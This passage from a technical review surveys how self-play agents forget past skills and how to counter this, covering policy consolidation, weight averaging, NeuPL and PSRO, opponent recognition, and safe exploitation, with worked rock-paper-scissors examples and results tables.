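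Forgetting is not the most likely explanation, since there is no sign that KataGo could ever counter this attack. Training against its old versions would not have helped if none of them used it. Adding the attack to training helps only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several defences, including alternately training a new attacker and training the program to resist it. Some of the defended programs withstood known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program.

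## Protecting old skills inside the agent's network

A designer can also change the agent instead of the opponents. Policy consolidation, the method Kaplanis and colleagues tested on wrestling robots, needs no stored opponents. It trains eight networks of the same design, but only one, the visible network, chooses actions. The seven hidden networks follow the visible network's behaviour at increasingly slow speeds and pull it back toward how it behaved earlier.

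Policy consolidation is based on a model of memory in the connections between brain cells. In this model, each connection is like a chain of beakers joined by tubes. Learning adds liquid to the first beaker or removes liquid from it. The deeper beakers are wider and have narrower tubes, so their levels change slowly, and liquid flows back from them when the first beaker's level drops. An earlier version of the method applied this model to each weight of a network. But a small change in the weights can greatly change behaviour, so policy consolidation compares the networks' action probabilities instead.

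Training maximises a reward term minus a speed term and a chain term:

reward term = mean of (π₁ / π₁′) × advantage

speed term = mean of Σₖ β ωᵏ⁻¹ D(πₖ ‖ πₖ′)

chain term = mean of c D(π₁ ‖ π₂′) + Σₖ≥₂ [ω D(πₖ ‖ πₖ₋₁′) + D(πₖ ‖ πₖ₊₁′)]

Here π₁ is the visible policy, π₂ to π₈ are the hidden ones, and a prime marks a policy before the current update. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies have identical action probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart.

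- The reward term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected, so good actions become more likely.
- The speed term limits how far each network moves in one update. With ω = 4, the limit on the eighth network is 4⁷, or 16,384, times as strong as the limit on the first.
- The chain term pulls neighbouring networks together. The constant c sets how strongly the first hidden network holds the visible one. Each hidden network follows its faster neighbour and, with a quarter of the weight, its slower one. The eighth has no slower neighbour, so that part is zero.

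### The sumo test

The wrestlers were simulated four-legged "ants" that trained for 600 million time steps, always against the latest version of themselves. Kaplanis and colleagues saved past versions only for testing, and the final consolidated agents beat almost all of them.

The comparison agents used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Agents with a weak penalty on these changes, or a penalty that adjusted during training, lost to a significant share of their past selves. Agents trained with a version that clips large changes instead of penalising them had very uneven results against their past selves. Agents with a strong penalty forgot little but were weaker than the consolidated agents at every stage of training.

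An agent can therefore keep its old skills just by learning slowly, and one that never changed would break even with all its past selves. The consolidated agents did more than keep old skills, since by the end they were better on average than every comparison agent. However, their lead over the self-adjusting version was small, and there were only three consolidated runs.

In a separate experiment, the slow hidden networks didn't hold usable copies of old policies. Kaplanis and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid whose legs switched between small and large every million steps, and then let each hidden network control the body. All the hidden networks got worse soon after each switch, and the visible network outperformed them at almost all times. Kaplanis and colleagues point out that training matches the networks' choices one step at a time, which doesn't ensure that a hidden network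 could carry out a whole sequence of actions by itself.

The formulas suggest a related weakness, because they average only over situations that the visible policy meets now. The method resists overwriting in those situations, but if opponents stop attacking early, no term directly protects the agent's response to an early attack. Whether the agent keeps that response then depends on what the shared weights happen to preserve.

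Consolidation trains eight networks at every update instead of one, so it takes eight times the memory of a single policy network, however many opponents the agent meets. Learning can also be slow at first, because the hidden networks start as copies of the untrained policy and keep the agent close to it. In the humanoid experiment, shortening the longest timescale did much more harm than using fewer networks to cover the same range of timescales. The agent also struggled when the legs changed much more often, perhaps because one network can't easily represent both ways of walking unless its input shows which body the agent has.

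### A pull toward the past in rock-paper-scissors

Penalizing an agent for moving away from its old policies cannot resolve a strategic conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, any policy's payoffs against always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors add up to zero. Suppose an agent has learned to play rock against scissors and is now learning to play paper against rock. If the penalty stops it halfway, at half rock and half paper, it earns 0.5 against rock, 0 against scissors and −0.5 against paper. A different penalty would change which opponents it beats and by how much, but the total would still be zero.

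A pull toward the past can, however, stop the policy from circling. Let x be the policy's deviation from equilibrium, as before, and let z be the deviation of a copy that follows it slowly. With tiny steps, a chain of two networks then behaves roughly like this:

dx/dt = Ax − τ(x − z)

dz/dt = κ(x − z)

Here τ is the strength of the pull and κ is the speed of the copy. As the policy circles, the copy lags behind it on a smaller circle, so the pull points backwards and inwards. The inward part brings the policy closer to equilibrium. Solving the equations shows that this works for any positive τ and κ, but the speed of the copy matters a lot. The table uses τ = 0.5 and measures time in laps of the original circle.

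| Speed of the copy (κ) | What happens to the policy's distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 (frozen at the starting policy) | Settles at 28% of its starting value |
| 0.1 | Eventually halves every 2 laps |
| 1 | Eventually halves every half lap |
| 10 | Eventually halves every 15 laps |
| Unlimited (always equal to the policy) | Never shrinks |

A frozen copy permanently biases the agent toward its old policy, but a copy that follows the agent too closely barely resists change. Designers rarely know how long the game's cycle is, and a chain with many timescales is more likely to include one that suits it. Damping also has a drawback, because an agent at equilibrium no longer beats its old opponents.

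### Damping and averaging in large games

Real updates have a finite size h, which pushes the policy outwards. If the agent is pulled toward equal probabilities with strength τ, its distance from equilibrium shrinks only if

h < 2τ / (3 + τ²)

Weakening the pull reduces its bias but also requires smaller steps. The upper limit on step size falls from 0.31 at τ = 0.5 to 0.066 at τ = 0.1.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, applied this principle to Stratego, a board game in which players can't tell which of their opponent's pieces is which. Their program, Ataraxos, learned by self-play, making large updates under a strong pull toward random legal moves early in training and reducing both later. When the pull weakened too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped. When the pull weakened too fast, the program improved rapidly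 at first, but then its play lost variety and with it much of its ability to learn, and it was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Damped self-play can therefore produce very strong agents, though Sokota and colleagues don't report how the program performed against its own earlier versions. Theory also supports damping in games with hidden information. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves that a common family of learning rules can cycle in such games, and that suitable changes to the rewards make them converge to a slightly altered equilibrium.

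A cheaper way to use the past is to average the network's weights during training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which each player sees only the area around its own territory. It practised only against its current self. For use against people, they gave it a running average of its weights:

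new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

An average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates may retain behaviour against opponents the current version no longer meets, and may also smooth out abrupt changes. In three large training runs, the average outperformed the current weights at every test from 4,000 updates on. Its mean lead was 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. It was behind early in training because it still contained much of the untrained network.

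None of these tests used earlier opponents, so smoothing alone might explain the lead. In rock-paper-scissors, a running average whose time constant equals one full cycle of the policy would stay 16% as far from equilibrium as the policy itself. But Straka and colleagues don't feed the average back into training, so unlike consolidation, it can't stop the underlying policy from cycling. Averaging needs only one extra copy of the weights and doesn't slow learning.

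### Simpler policies

Malloy and colleagues penalise complexity instead of change. They subtract β times I from the agent's reward, where I is the mutual information between the situation and the agent's action:

I = H(action) − H(action given the situation)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If an agent always goes left in one of two equally common situations and right in the other, I is one bit. If it acts the same way in both, I is zero. Malloy and colleagues point out that this penalty is similar to consolidation. Consolidation pulls a policy toward its earlier versions, while the penalty pulls it toward its average behaviour across situations. They hoped that simpler policies would be less closely fitted to the current opponents.

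Malloy and colleagues tested the penalty in four small tasks in which agents move around a plane, with five runs per setting. With a suitable β, rewards were higher or steadier in the two cooperative tasks and in a contest over a target location. In a task that mixed cooperation with competition, the penalty didn't help, and a β that had worked elsewhere reduced the reward. All these rewards were measured during training, and the agents weren't tested against earlier opponents, so the results are only weak evidence about forgetting.

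The penalty might reduce overwriting by discouraging responses that suit only the latest opponent, but it doesn't take earlier opponents into account. It could even encourage forgetting in the invented strategy game from the first section. An agent that scouts and builds defences only when it sees soldiers incurs a higher penalty than one that always invests in growth, because its actions depend on the situation. The method needs almost no extra memory, but the designer has to find a new β for each task because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards.

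### A new sub-network for each opponent

Qin and colleagues protect old skills by freezing them. Their agent consists of a growing set of sub-networks, each a complete policy, and a selector that chooses one of them at every decision. Each round of training has three parts:

1. The agent adds a new sub-network and trains it against opponents drawn evenly from a pool. The earlier sub-networks don't change.
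2. The opponent trains a new policy against the agent's sub-networks, each of which plays about equally often, and adds this policy to the pool.
3. During these games, the program records which sub-network acted in each situation. The selector learns to predict this from what the agent has seen and done so far in the game.

This training teaches the selector to reproduce, one decision at a time, the play of an agent that picks a sub-network at random before each game. It doesn't teach the selector which sub-network would do best. Suppose one of two sub-networks always bets in a certain position and the other bets a quarter of the time. After a bet, the selector should choose the first with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, because 80% of the random-picking agent's bets there would come from the first.

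Freezing sub-networks directly addresses overwriting, but the selector keeps changing and needs stored old examples. Freezing helps less with strategic conflict, because even the best mixture of rock, paper and scissors sub-networks wins only as often as it loses.

Qin and colleagues compared their expanding agent in Kuhn poker with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a single network to imitate the average of all its past best responses. They measured the duality gap, which is zero at equilibrium. The expanding agent improved faster at first and reached a gap of 0.08 after at most 5 million games. The single network got closer to equilibrium, with a gap of 0.03, but after 10 million games.

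In the second game, Treasure Hunting, two players on a small grid collect treasures and steal them from each other. Qin and colleagues trained new adversaries against saved versions of each agent. The losses of a single network without a pool fluctuated over training. The expanding agent and a single network that trained against a pool both became harder to exploit, and the expanding agent was only slightly better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the pool.

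In Mini-RTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, the expanding agent won an average of 50.5% of games against the ten opponents from its own training. A single network with a pool won an average of 48.6% against the ten from its own training. The two agents faced different sets of opponents, so a direct match is more informative. In a direct match, a version of the expanding agent in which both sides trained at the same time won 52.2% of games against the single network with a pool.

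The best evidence about retention comes from matches against two scripted programs that never change and that no agent met in training. As training went on, the win rates of agents without sub-networks fell notably against these programs, while those of the expanding agents fell little or not at all. A drop shows that an agent has lost some ability, but there are two possible causes. Training may have overwritten old skills, or the agent may have adopted a strategy that works against learning opponents but loses to scripted ones.

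Memory use grows with every opponent, and each new sub-network has to learn to play largely from scratch. Qin and colleagues stopped at ten sub-networks in the two larger games but allowed 40 in Kuhn poker. They note that adding too many requires more training data and a more complex selector.

### One network for a whole population

Liu and colleagues' method, NeuPL, stores many policies in a single network and selects each one with a label. The label lists the opponents that the policy should counter and how often each appears. For example, the label (0.5, 0.5, 0) selects a policy meant to counter an even mixture of policies 1 and 2.

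At the start of each training game, the program picks a policy at random and draws its opponent from the mixture on its label. The same network plays both sides, with a different label for each. From time to time, the program estimates how well the policies do against one another and updates the labels. In the main version, each policy's label becomes an equilibrium mixture of the policies before it, as in PSRO. But PSRO finishes one policy before starting the next, whereas NeuPL keeps training all of them.

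Old policies therefore remain part of every stage of training, which counters overwriting much as replay does. NeuPL can also handle a strategic conflict, because it can play rock under one label and paper under another, but someone has to choose the label. If nothing is known about the opponent, Liu and colleagues suggest drawing a label from the equilibrium mixture, which gives up the chance to exploit that opponent.

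Sharing weights also means new policies don't have to relearn basic skills. Liu and colleagues tested this in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a grid, collect items and try to infer what the other is collecting. They trained new agents against fixed mixtures of NeuPL policies. Agents that started from random weights learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies but failed against mixtures of the first four or seven. Agents that inherited NeuPL's layers for perception and memory beat all three mixtures.

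In the same game, a NeuPL population of eight policies exploited PSRO populations of eight, even when PSRO had made twice as many updates. Storing the whole NeuPL population takes little more space than storing one policy, but 30% of the training games were used to estimate how the policies perform against each other. Liu and colleagues prove that the method reaches an equilibrium if there is room for enough policies and training always finds the exact best response. A neural network can only approximate that response.

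Sharing weights also means that training for one label can damage the policy under another, a risk that an ordinary pool avoids. Since the opponents are in the same network, they can get worse too. Liu and colleagues try to limit this by feeding the label only into the final part of the network, so that the policies share general skills but keep their strategic choices more separate. They don't compare early saved copies of a policy with what the network later plays in the same role, which would show directly how much it forgets.

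Later work has kept the shared network and changed how the population grows. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2024) returns to training one best response at a time against fixed policies, and trains the shared network to imitate each best response as that response learns. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) describes this line of work as aiming to reduce storage and allow transfer between policies. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a variant of NeuPL to produce varied policies for study by sampling new labels after training.

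*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent comparison. It tests PSRO and NeuPL on a 13-card bidding game, with the same four rules for mixing opponents. Two of the rules, AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics, are based on models of evolution. Each score is the exploitability of a population's best mixture, so lower is better.

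| Rule for mixing opponents | PSRO, 19 million steps | NeuPL, 19 million steps | PSRO, 154 million steps | NeuPL, 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.337 | 0.193 | 0.142 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.244 | 0.178 | 0.132 |
| Even | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.230 | 0.170 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.563 | 0.366 | 0.334 |

NeuPL was ahead under every rule, and its lead was larger early in training, as one would expect if new policies build on shared skills. Some of the final differences are small compared with the variation between the four runs.

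Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 0.046. It also uses shared networks, but it trains several candidate policies in each round and adds the one that makes the population hardest to exploit. They prove that for any rule that chooses opponents only from results within the population, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every possible strategy first, even with exact best responses.

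## Recognising the opponent during play

Zhou and colleagues favour a different remedy for agents that will meet opponents their designer doesn't control. They give the agent a memory of the current episode so that it can identify its opponent and respond accordingly. In rock-paper-scissors, an episode is a match of many rounds. A policy with memory bases each move on the rounds already played in the match, instead of using the same three probabilities every round like the policies in the earlier examples. Its memory is cleared before the next match.

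Memory eases a strategic conflict because it lets an agent respond differently to different opponents. No fixed set of probabilities beats all three of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors. But an agent that plays any move in the first round and then counters the move it saw beats each of them. Over ten rounds it scores at least 8, since it can lose only the first round and wins the other nine. NeuPL's shared network could also switch responses, but someone had to supply the label, whereas this agent infers it from the opponent's first move.

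The weights don't change during the match, so adapting to one opponent can't overwrite the response to another, although further training still can.

### Counting moves

Zhou and colleagues wrote a simple rule for repeated rock-paper-scissors. The agent keeps three running totals, one for each move, and updates them after every round:

hₜ = γhₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ is 1 for the move the opponent has just played and 0 for the other two. The agent then plays whatever beats the move with the largest total. With γ = 1 the totals are plain counts. A smaller γ gives recent moves more weight, which helps if the opponent changes.

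This rule is not quite statistically optimal, although they call it that. Against an opponent that plays 42% rock, 20% paper and 38% scissors, the rule settles on paper, which averages only 0.04 per round because it often loses to scissors, while rock would average 0.18. If all opponent mixtures are equally likely, the rule settles on the wrong move against one opponent in six. In a long match it averages 0.417 per round, compared with 0.444 for the best response.

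They also trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one round to the next, against a new randomly drawn opponent in each episode. Within hundreds of episodes, the network earned about as much as the counting rule. Any policy without memory averages zero against these opponents, so the gain must come from memory. However, each opponent kept the same probabilities throughout an episode, and training covered the whole range of probabilities. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about opponents that learn during a match.

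### How many rounds recognition takes

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be rock-heavy (50% rock and 25% each of the other two moves) or scissors-heavy (50% scissors and 25% each of the other two). Each rock the opponent plays doubles the odds that it is rock-heavy, each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. If the agent has seen D more rocks than scissors, the odds are 2ᴰ to 1 that the opponent is rock-heavy. A lead of five for either move makes the agent about 97% sure of the opponent's type and takes 19 rounds on average to reach.

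The right response, paper to the rock-heavy opponent or rock to the scissors-heavy one, earns 0.25 points per round. An agent that plays all three moves equally often until it is 97% sure of the opponent's style therefore gives up about 4.7 points. It does better if it acts on its current guess, playing paper if it has seen more rocks than scissors and rock otherwise. Over a long match, it then scores an average of only 2 points less than an agent that knows the style from the start. The table shows average total scores.

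| Length of match | Knows the style | Acts on its current guess | Always plays rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 100 rounds | 25 | 23 | 12.5 |

Without memory, an agent can do no better here than always playing rock, and memory improves on that only slightly in a ten-round match. Similar opponents take much longer to tell apart. If an opponent plays its favoured move with a probability of 40% and the others with 30% each, the agent needs about 113 rounds to reach the same certainty.

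### Four kinds of driver

In Zhou and colleagues' driving example, the agent drives on a two-lane road 30 positions long, with another car 10 positions ahead. At each step a car moves forward, changes lane or stays where it is. The agent loses 1 point per time step and 30 per crash. A greedy policy always tries to pass, and a conservative one always stays behind. An adaptive policy estimates which of four types the other driver is most likely to be, then passes passive drivers and stays behind aggressive ones.

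| Other driver | Forward / change lane / stay | Greedy | Conservative | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, fast | 90% / 10% / 0% | −29.0 | −29.0 | −29.0 |
| Passive, slow | 20% / 10% / 70% | −33.4 | −94.3 | −33.3 |
| Aggressive, fast | 30% / 70% / 0% | −660.3 | −70.1 | −70.9 |
| Aggressive, slow | 20% / 70% / 10% | −237.3 | −94.5 | −95.3 |
| Mixture of all four | varies | −227.5 | −71.1 | −57.3 |

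Having to recognise the opponent lowers the adaptive policy's score against aggressive drivers by less than one point, probably because it can observe the other car before getting close to it. Nearly all of its advantage over the conservative policy comes from passing slow, passive drivers.

Zhou and colleagues wrote all three policies by hand, and the adaptive one chooses among the same four types that appear in the test. The example shows how valuable recognition can be, but it doesn't show that a network would learn to recognise opponents or that recognition would work with real drivers.

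### When the record is too thin

An agent needs far more data in larger games, because it must learn how the opponent behaves in many situations. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) studied this in two-player Texas hold'em poker. They built a model of an over-aggressive program from its past games and computed responses that relied on the model to different degrees. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 games, relying on it more produced a player that won less from the program and was easier to exploit.

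Even a million games were no use for modelling a program if it had played them against itself. The program never entered many of the situations that a different opponent would create, so the model's predictions there were guesses. Johanson and Bowling address this by trusting the model separately in each situation, according to how much data supports it.

Some information stays hidden however long the agent watches. When a poker player folds, for example, nobody sees the cards, so an agent that only watches can't distinguish between two opponents who fold equally often, one mostly with weak hands and the other more often with strong ones. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proposes that the agent sometimes steer the game to a point where both players must show their cards. The agent considers only plans whose worst-case expected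 result stays above a chosen minimum. Once it knows how often the opponent continues with each hand, it finds the folding rate by subtraction. In one simulated test with a million hands, this raised the gain the agent could guarantee against that opponent from 0.485 to 0.692. The method assumes that the opponent's policy never changes, but in co-learning it would.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how much a best response loses to opponents it wasn't designed for. They computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs and played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to every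 other opponent. A60 beat all six responses designed for other programs.

The alternative assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. The resulting response to A60 won only 582 from it, but its worst loss to any other opponent was 45. The near-equilibrium program did not lose to any opponent, but it won just 93 from A60.

Johanson and colleagues then let an agent choose among four stored responses during 1,000-hand matches, based on how well each was doing. Against two competition programs that had not been used to design the responses, the cautious responses won more than near-equilibrium play did, while pure best responses did badly. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar opponent for a known type therefore does much better if its responses allow for that mistake.

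### Opponents that deceive

An opponent can also exploit the agent's method of recognition. If the opponent knows the counting rule, it can predict the agent's next move and win every round. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) points out this weakness in fictitious play, which also responds to how often the opponent has played each move. The same strategic conflict therefore arises between policies with memory.

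The opponent can also feign a style. Suppose it plays rock 20 times and loses each time to paper. If the agent uses plain counts and breaks ties in favour of rock and then paper, the opponent can win the next 21 rounds with scissors and the following 21 with paper, finishing 22 points ahead. With γ = 0.9, the agent stops playing paper after only six scissors, so the first switch no longer recovers the 20 points lost during the feint. But the agent's estimate then depends on roughly the last ten rounds, which makes it less reliable against an opponent that isn't changing.

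McCracken and Bowling limit the damage with ε-safe strategies, which can lose at most ε per round, on average, below the value the agent can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that suspects too much rock could play rock 33% of the time, paper 43% and scissors 23%. It would earn 0.2 per round against always-rock and lose at most 0.1 against anyone. Their algorithm adjusts ε as the match goes on:

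ε for the next round = ε now + small allowance + (expected payoff this round − guaranteed value)

The expected payoff is the average result that the agent's chosen probabilities would give against the opponent's actual move. The agent can therefore take more risk after doing well, and it moves back towards equal probabilities after doing badly. The allowance in round t is 1/t, so the total expected loss over 1,000 rounds can't exceed about 7.5 points.

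Adding the algorithm to each of 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, one at a time, significantly raised the scores of 15 and significantly lowered none. One program's score over 1,000 rounds against the competition's winner improved from −519 to −14, and it still beat weak opponents. The strongest programs gained almost nothing, because they rarely misjudged an opponent badly enough to need protection.

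The agent needs the allowance in this game because it would otherwise have to start with equal probabilities. Every opponent breaks even against those, so the agent would never win anything to risk. In some other games, opponents make mistakes that lower their expected payoff even against equilibrium play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes later algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that use these "gifts" to exploit an opponent while keeping the agent's expected payoff at or above the value of the game.

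### Exposure to a second opponent

*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) measured how adapting to one opponent makes an agent vulnerable to another. Two agents control different joints of one simulated body, one trying to move it forward and the other backward. The forward agent first trains against a pool of five opponents. It then adapts to an unfamiliar exploiter using data from ten episodes, while a second exploiter learns to beat the adapting agent.

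In the table, an adaptation score of 1 means the same result as training directly against the first exploiter, and a robustness score of 1 means the same result as training only against the pool.

| What the agent trains against | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first exploiter itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The original pool | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
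| A model of the first exploiter | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| A model kept close to the pool | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Keeping the model close to the pool reduced adaptation somewhat but restored most or all of the robustness. Shen and How chose the method's settings using results against these same two exploiters, so it might do less well against new ones. Their agent also adapts by changing its weights, so it could overwrite old skills, unlike an agent that relies on memory alone.

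### Adapting in context

Recent agents often use transformers, networks that can draw on a long record of past events when choosing an action. Such an agent can adapt in context, changing its behaviour as the record grows while its weights stay fixed. *StratFormer* (2026) applies this to games with hidden information, without a separate module for identifying the opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a language model read the record of earlier negotiations and play the opponent, so that the agent can predict the opponent's replies. The language model imitates the opponent's average behaviour over time, much as the counting rule does with γ = 1.

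Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each learner played half its episodes against randomly drawn fixed policies and half against another learner, without being told which. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to identify its opponent and reach a best response within the episode.

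This ability made the agent exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze the agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Learners trained on the full mixture also came to cooperate, but they ended in mutual defection if they were given their opponent's identity or never played the fixed policies. The mixture resembles an opponent pool, since the agents face varied opponents throughout training.

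A fixed range of training opponents still limits what an agent can recognise. *SOM* (2026) describes an earlier method, OEOM, that keeps widening the range by generating varied opponents, and trains an agent to adapt to them in context.

### Partners and messages

An agent can rely on a partner's announced intentions instead of inferring them only if it uses the announcement. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents with partly overlapping interests on games with new random payoffs in each round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting.

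The messages came to predict the sender's next action, but the receiver mostly ignored them. When the researchers varied the message and held everything else fixed, the receiver's choice barely changed in 89% of games with two actions per player and in 99.9% of games with eight. The link between the sender's messages and its actions was just as strong when each receiver had seen only random messages throughout training. The link almost vanished when the sender used separate networks for speaking and acting, so it was largely a by-product of using the same layers for both.

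Zhou and colleagues infer that the receiver had learned a response to its partner's usual policy and would adapt poorly if the partner changed, even if the partner announced the change. That is plausible, but Lowe and colleagues didn't test a change of partner. They found that the messages added little to what the receiver could already predict from the payoffs, so the receiver had little to gain from using them.

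*CooT* (2025) tested new partners in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Its transformer adapts to each partner using a record of their earlier episodes together. With unfamiliar partners, its scores improved over the first 15 episodes and then held steady, while competing methods improved more slowly or by a smaller amount. When a partner switched between an active and a still style, the transformer recovered in five or six episodes.
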